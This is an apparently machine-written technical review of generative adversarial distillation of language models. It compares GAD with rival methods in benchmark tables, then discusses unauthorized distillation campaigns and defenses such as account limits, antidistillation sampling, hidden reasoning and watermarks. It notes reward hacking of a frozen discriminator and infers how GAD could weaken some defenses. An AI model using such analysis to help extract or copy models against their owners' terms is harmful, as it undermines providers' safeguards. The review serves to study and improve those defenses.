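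GRGC's gains don't seem to come from longer answers. With a Qwen 1.5B student, its LMSYS answers averaged 336 tokens, compared with 396 for GAD and 329 for the teacher, and scored 1.3 points higher than GAD's.

Cui and colleagues' own runs also support GAD's advantage over SeqKD. Their main results cover two teachers, GPT-5-Chat and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0, and GAD had the higher judge score in 37 of 40 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions involved the smallest student, Llama 1B.

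### How much of the gap to the teacher GAD closes

Qwen2.5 3B appears in both the original paper and Cui and colleagues' reruns, so its LMSYS scores show how much depends on the judge:

| Judge and training run | Undistilled | SeqKD | GAD | Teacher | Gap closed by GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 51.7 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rerun | 45.8 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 49% |
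| GPT-OSS-120B, rerun | 54.8 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 15% |

GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI. The original run had two adversarial epochs with 256 prompts per batch and the rerun had one with 128, but this probably explains little of the difference between 53% and 15%. Qwen2.5-72B also judged the rerun, and by its scores the rerun closed 49% of the gap. When Cui and colleagues trained GAD for a second epoch, the score under that judge rose by less than 0.1 points.

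With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher was much larger, and GAD closed little of it. GAD's answers beat the reference in only 50.1% of cases, compared with 54.7% for SeqKD and 49.5% for the undistilled student. The claim that GAD closes about half the gap therefore depends heavily on the judge.

### Tests with checkable answers

Some of Cui and colleagues' tests don't use judge models. In one, they gave Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to Qwen 1.5B students distilled on LMSYS prompts, only 3.4% of which involved mathematics.

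| Qwen 1.5B student | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undistilled | 46.4% |
| SeqKD | 39.8% |
| GAD | 44.0% |
| GRGC | 49.6% |

Imitating chat answers with SeqKD made the student noticeably worse at mathematics, and GAD avoided most of that loss. The GAD student solved 12 fewer problems out of 500 than the undistilled model, a difference that could be chance. Because GAD raised chat scores but left mathematics flat or slightly worse, it probably transferred the teacher's style more than its ability.

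IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Under strict checking, the 3B student scored 66.9% with SeqKD, 68.4% with GAD and 71.0% with GRGC. The 1.5B student scored 54.6% with SeqKD, 54.3% with GAD and 56.1% with GRGC. Cui and colleagues give no IFEval scores for the undistilled models, so we can't tell whether distillation improved the students' scores.

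They also trained a 1.5B student on 30,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, many of them over 8,000 tokens. GAD scored 15.1% and 45.6% on two mathematics tests, compared with 14.0% and 43.8% for SeqKD and 11.4% and 43.5% for the undistilled student. So GAD can run on answers far longer than chat replies, but its lead over SeqKD was about three problems on one test and six on the other. GRGC did better on both, at 17.7% and 49.1%.

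*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported a worse result for GAD. Hong and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B from a GPT-5.2 chat model on competition mathematics and compared GAD with methods in which a capable model grades the student's answers during training. In on-policy verbal distillation (OVD), the teacher does the grading. In their own method, ROPD, the teacher compares several of its own answers with the student's, writes a list of weighted criteria, and checks each student answer against them.

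| Qwen3-4B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| GAD | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| OVD | 61.6% | 55.7% |
| Single grade from a judge model | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| ROPD | 65.0% | 58.8% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The size of the difference makes sense if GAD's discriminator mostly learns style. The discriminator is a 4B network that began as a copy of the student, so it has little basis for distinguishing a correct proof from a fluent wrong one, which GPT-5.2 can often do. The student also ran with its "thinking" mode off, so the other methods may have worked partly by drawing out reasoning skills it already had.

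Hong and colleagues trained for one epoch on about 17,000 problems, which may be too little data for a discriminator to learn from. But GAD would have to improve a great deal to catch up. Its remaining advantage is that it needs only the teacher's initial answers, whereas OVD and ROPD query the teacher throughout training.

### How fresh the negatives must be

The SODA and GAD results seem to conflict on whether a student's old answers are good enough as negatives. When Chen and colleagues replaced SODA's negatives with newer student answers partway through training, scores fell. Qwen 3B's score dropped from 49.2 to 48.5 with resampling at step 100, and to 47.8 with resampling at step 200. Llama 3B's scores fell similarly. Yet Ye and colleagues found that a frozen discriminator, which never sees the student's newer answers, led to reward hacking after about 300 steps.

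I don't think these results conflict, because the two methods use negatives differently. In GAD, the student keeps generating new answers and can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator's errors, so the discriminator needs fresh negatives to correct them. SODA doesn't need this correction because its student generates nothing during the DPO phase and has no outside score to exploit.

Fresh negatives can also cause a problem in SODA that they don't cause in GAD. DPO makes every negative less likely relative to the teacher's answer, even a good one. As the student improves, more of its new answers are nearly as good as the teacher's, but DPO still trains it away from them. GAD's discriminator also learns to score good student answers below the teacher's. However, GRPO compares the student's answers only with each other, so the best of the eight still becomes more likely.

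Ma and colleagues' pool of persistent negatives covers only about the last 16 steps, so even the oldest come from a student much like the current one. Their results therefore don't show that GAD can use very old answers. Baseten's experiment is closer to the frozen case, since most of its discriminator stopped learning after the warmup, yet answer length stayed stable for 2,400 steps. Light updating may therefore be enough to prevent the most obvious kind of reward hacking. To find out how old the negatives can be, someone would need to vary their age over hundreds of steps while keeping the rest of GAD the same.

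## Unauthorized distillation and the defenses against it in 2026

GAD needs only text that a paying customer can collect, so it can also be used for unauthorized distillation, where the model owner's terms forbid the practice. Security researchers class this as model extraction, an attack that reproduces a model, or its behavior, by querying it. Some extraction attacks target the model's parameters. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers recovered the projection layers of production language models through their APIs. GAD trains a student with its own weights to answer as the teacher does, without recovering any of the teacher's parameters.

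### What GAD requires from the teacher

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker by a query budget (how many API calls it can make), a data budget (how many different prompts it has) and an interface profile (what the API accepts and returns). The paper sets no limit on the attacker's own computing, because the provider can't control it.

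The original GAD study had a query budget and a data budget of about 200,000 each. It called the teacher once per prompt, through an interface that returned only text. SeqKD on the same data has the same budgets and interface. The two methods differ only in what the customer computes locally, so a provider cannot tell from its traffic which one a customer plans to use. GAD also sends the teacher no queries during training, which Cui and colleagues consider its practical advantage over OVD.

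GAD therefore changes how much an attacker gains from each answer. It might also reduce the number of answers an attacker needs, but the published comparisons use the same data for SeqKD and GAD, so they don't show how many more answers SeqKD would need to match GAD.

Some attackers don't need to query the model. Ye and colleagues released about 192,000 of GPT-5-Chat's answers along with the method, and no control on OpenAI's API can affect copies that people have already downloaded. But the answers come from a 2025 model responding to ordinary chat prompts, so they would be of little use for copying the coding or reasoning of a 2026 frontier model.

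### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them:

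| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of GAD's 200,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 755 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 115 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 60 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 17 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 2 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have matched the size of GAD's dataset in about an hour and a half, and the 20,000 answers in Baseten's replication in about ten minutes. The comparison is rough, because an exchange could be one step of a long coding task or a request to clean up data, while GAD's teacher answers were a few hundred tokens of chat. Still, labs collecting on this scale have little reason to save queries, so GAD's appeal to them would be a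 better student from the same data.

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's brand outside China), and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They advised US companies to detect suspicious use, share information with each other and subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers.

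Anthropic's two reports and the agencies' summary of the tactics they observed do not name GAD or any other method that trains a student against a discriminator. The closest example of on-policy training in these accounts is from February, when Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. That resembles OVD and ROPD, whose grading requests a provider can see, more than it resembles GAD.

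These reports don't mention GAD, but that is only weak evidence that nobody uses it. A provider sees the queries and usually has to guess how the answers are used. Anthropic saw some training pipelines because SenseTime used Claude to write its own, but if a lab trained its discriminator elsewhere, Claude's traffic would not show it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, uses "adversarial distillation" for any systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve another, with the customer as the adversary. In GAD, "adversarial" refers instead to the contest between the student and the discriminator, which takes place whether or not the teacher's owner has given permission.

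### How much distillation explains

Anthropic objects to collecting distillation data covertly, through fraudulent accounts and without permission. It calls distillation itself a legitimate method and says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models. The three agencies do not object to distillation itself either.

It is harder to say how much distillation has achieved. The agencies put it at the core of the Chinese companies' work, while Anthropic wrote in February that these labs' rapid advances depend on it "in significant part", which leaves more room for other causes. The exchange counts measure how much data the labs collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the labs took. This makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't show how the labs' models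 would have performed without the data.

Anthropic also argues that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy, while dangerous capabilities can, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. The GAD experiments measured chat quality, mathematics and instruction following, but not refusals of dangerous requests. A discriminator would probably reward a student for refusing prompts that the teacher refused, but an attacker who chooses the prompts can leave those out.

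### Limiting collection

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, describes new defenses. According to "early evidence", they cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A Chinese news report on the post, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* by 许, describes the main parts. Accounts created after August 31 can't edit the conversation history that Claude's reasoning depends on. Classifiers look for attempts to extract that reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of this traffic.

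The headline figure probably has little relevance to GAD. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted is 10 to 100 times lower, which is equivalent to the headline figure. The drop therefore seems to concern Claude's hidden reasoning. GAD can train on final answers, which every customer receives.

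Even a 99% cut across all traffic would leave plenty of data for GAD. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million, still more than seven times GAD's dataset. Anthropic wrote in February that high volume, narrow focus and repetitive prompts distinguish distillation from normal use, but collecting a dataset of GAD's size would produce only a faint volume signal.

These controls act before training starts, so they withhold the same answers from SeqKD and GAD and don't need to be tested separately on a GAD student.

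### Altering the answers

A provider can also let distillers collect answers but make those answers less useful for training. Libon and colleagues found that in published tests of such defenses, the attacker asks each question once and fine-tunes a student on the replies. None of the tests described below used a student trained on a discriminator's reward, so the claims below about GAD are inferred from its two stages, the fine-tuning warmup and the discriminator phase.

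Antidistillation sampling (ADS), a 2025 method, makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that would raise a student's error after training. It uses a small proxy student to estimate which tokens would do this. Libon and colleagues tested it on grade-school mathematics with a 7B teacher and a 3B student. At settings that preserved most of the teacher's usefulness, the teacher's accuracy fell by 20% and the student's by about 40%.

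GAD's warmup is the kind of training that ADS targets, so the damage there should be similar. The discriminator phase might add damage that ADS was not designed to cause. ADS answers often contain repetitive passages, which are easy to detect. The discriminator would learn that repetition marks the teacher's text and reward the student for repeating itself.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay close to its normal behavior and a student that gets what it can from the answers. If v(y) measures how much a student would gain from answer y, they prove that the teacher's best response is to release answers with probability

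p_released(y) ∝ p(y) e^(−w v(y))

where p is the undefended teacher and w sets the strength of the defense. Estimating v the way ADS does is expensive, so they substitute a cheap stand-in, the log of the teacher's probability divided by a proxy student's probability q̂. The formula then becomes

p_released(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−w) q̂(y)^w

The product-of-experts defense generates each token from a weighted blend of the teacher and the proxy. On mathematics problems, it takes about 1.6 times the teacher's normal generation time, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing defense. Students that adapted to a defense reached roughly 50% higher accuracy than standard tests suggest.

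The stand-in for v is the same log-ratio that GAD's ideal discriminator recovers, so the likely effect on GAD can be worked out in a simple case. Take the earlier example, in which the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. Suppose the proxy behaves exactly like the student and w is ½. Both answers then get a weight of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the defended teacher gives each of them half the time. The best discriminator now scores A above B by

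log [(0.5/0.2) / (0.5/0.8)] = log 4 = 1.39

which is half the undefended gap of 2.77. Since the size of the gap makes no difference under GRPO, the student moves towards A as strongly as before. But it now has reason to stop at 50%, where it matches the defended teacher, instead of going on to 80%.

In the ideal case, the defense limits how far a GAD student can improve but doesn't slow its early progress. In practice, the discriminator would make errors, which matter more when the true differences between scores are smaller. The proxy will also differ from the student, and the gap will grow as the student trains.

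### Tests against a naive attacker

Jiang compared nine simpler defenses with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B as the student and 10,000 prompts on mathematics, code and general topics. The attacker fine-tuned on whatever came back, without filtering it. These are the strongest versions of each defense:

| Defense | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
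| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang concludes that most defenses of this type barely hinder distillation. That may well be right, but the experiment does not report the student's scores before distillation. If fine-tuning taught the student little even without a defense, there was little for a defense to prevent, and scores close to the undefended ones would not show that it failed.

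A GAD student could lose more of its advantage to paraphrasing than Jiang's results for a fine-tuned student suggest. Paraphrasing keeps an answer's content but changes its wording and layout, and GAD seems to transfer style more than ability. Jiang's paraphraser was also another copy of the model that served as the student, so the paraphrased answers may have read more like the student's own and left less style to learn.

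Wrong answers would probably do most of their harm during the warmup. Jiang had the teacher write them in its usual style, and GAD's discriminator has little ability to detect errors, so it would give the same reward for sounding like the teacher whether the answers were right or wrong.

Cutting answers short would probably train the student to stop in mid-sentence too, because a discriminator could easily learn that the teacher's text does this and reward the student for doing the same. But GPT-5-Chat's LMSYS answers averaged only 329 tokens, so a limit of 512 would leave many of them whole.

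### Hiding the reasoning

Removing the reasoning also harmed honest customers more than any of Jiang's other defenses. The teacher's accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, because its reasoning was part of the answer. Frontier models can avoid this loss by reasoning in a separate text before they answer. The provider then shows customers the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

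According to 许, Anthropic's tests found that a student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell what share of the total gain is lost by training on summaries. Allouah and colleagues found that students trained on summaries from commercial models still picked up some of the teacher's ability.

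OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a layered defense, a large part of which is protecting exact reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei also reports that after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, students given exact reasoning outperformed students given summaries. This is the only comparison here that went beyond fine-tuning, but O’Shei does not say where the reward came from, so it can't be treated as a test of GAD.

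O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need to see them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, before it does something destructive. Summaries preserve some of that visibility, but customers can't check what a summary leaves out.

Hiding the teacher's reasoning would probably not have affected GAD's main results, which came from GPT-5-Chat's visible chat answers. But it does protect the abilities that GAD has had the most trouble transferring. The Qwen 1.5B student trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers did no better on Math500 than before distillation, which suggests that a discriminator does not reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its final answers. If a provider included reasoning summaries in the text, GAD would probably teach the student to imitate their style, whether or not the student's reasoning improved.

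### Tracing copies

The remaining approach is to try to prove copying after it happens. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words, too faint for readers to notice. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding text determines a "green" part of the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favors green tokens. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

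A student that learns the pattern only weakly can still be detected from many answers. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the student picks green tokens 55% of the time. A 300-token answer then contains about 165 green tokens instead of the expected 150, a difference of 1.7 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Over 100 such answers, the excess is about 1,500 tokens, or 17 standard deviations if the tokens are independent, which chance could not plausibly produce.

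A fingerprint is a more specific clue, such as an unusual reply to a particular prompt, that the owner plants and later looks for in a suspected copy. Jiang recommends watermarking and fingerprinting to providers because neither has to make answers worse, but did not test them.

GAD might unintentionally weaken a watermark. The warmup should pass on some of the pattern, because it trains the student on the teacher's exact words. In the second stage, the discriminator would more likely learn tone and layout, which are far easier to detect than a pattern that depends on a secret key. An ideal discriminator would also reward the watermark, because it is a real difference between the two models. The GAD student also shared fewer short word sequences with its teacher than the SeqKD student did, and those sequences carry this kind of watermark.

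A planted reply should survive better if its prompt is in the training data, because the student learns it directly during the warmup and a discriminator can easily recognize such an unusual reply. Researchers could test both predictions by training SeqKD and GAD students on the same marked answers and measuring how much of each mark remains.
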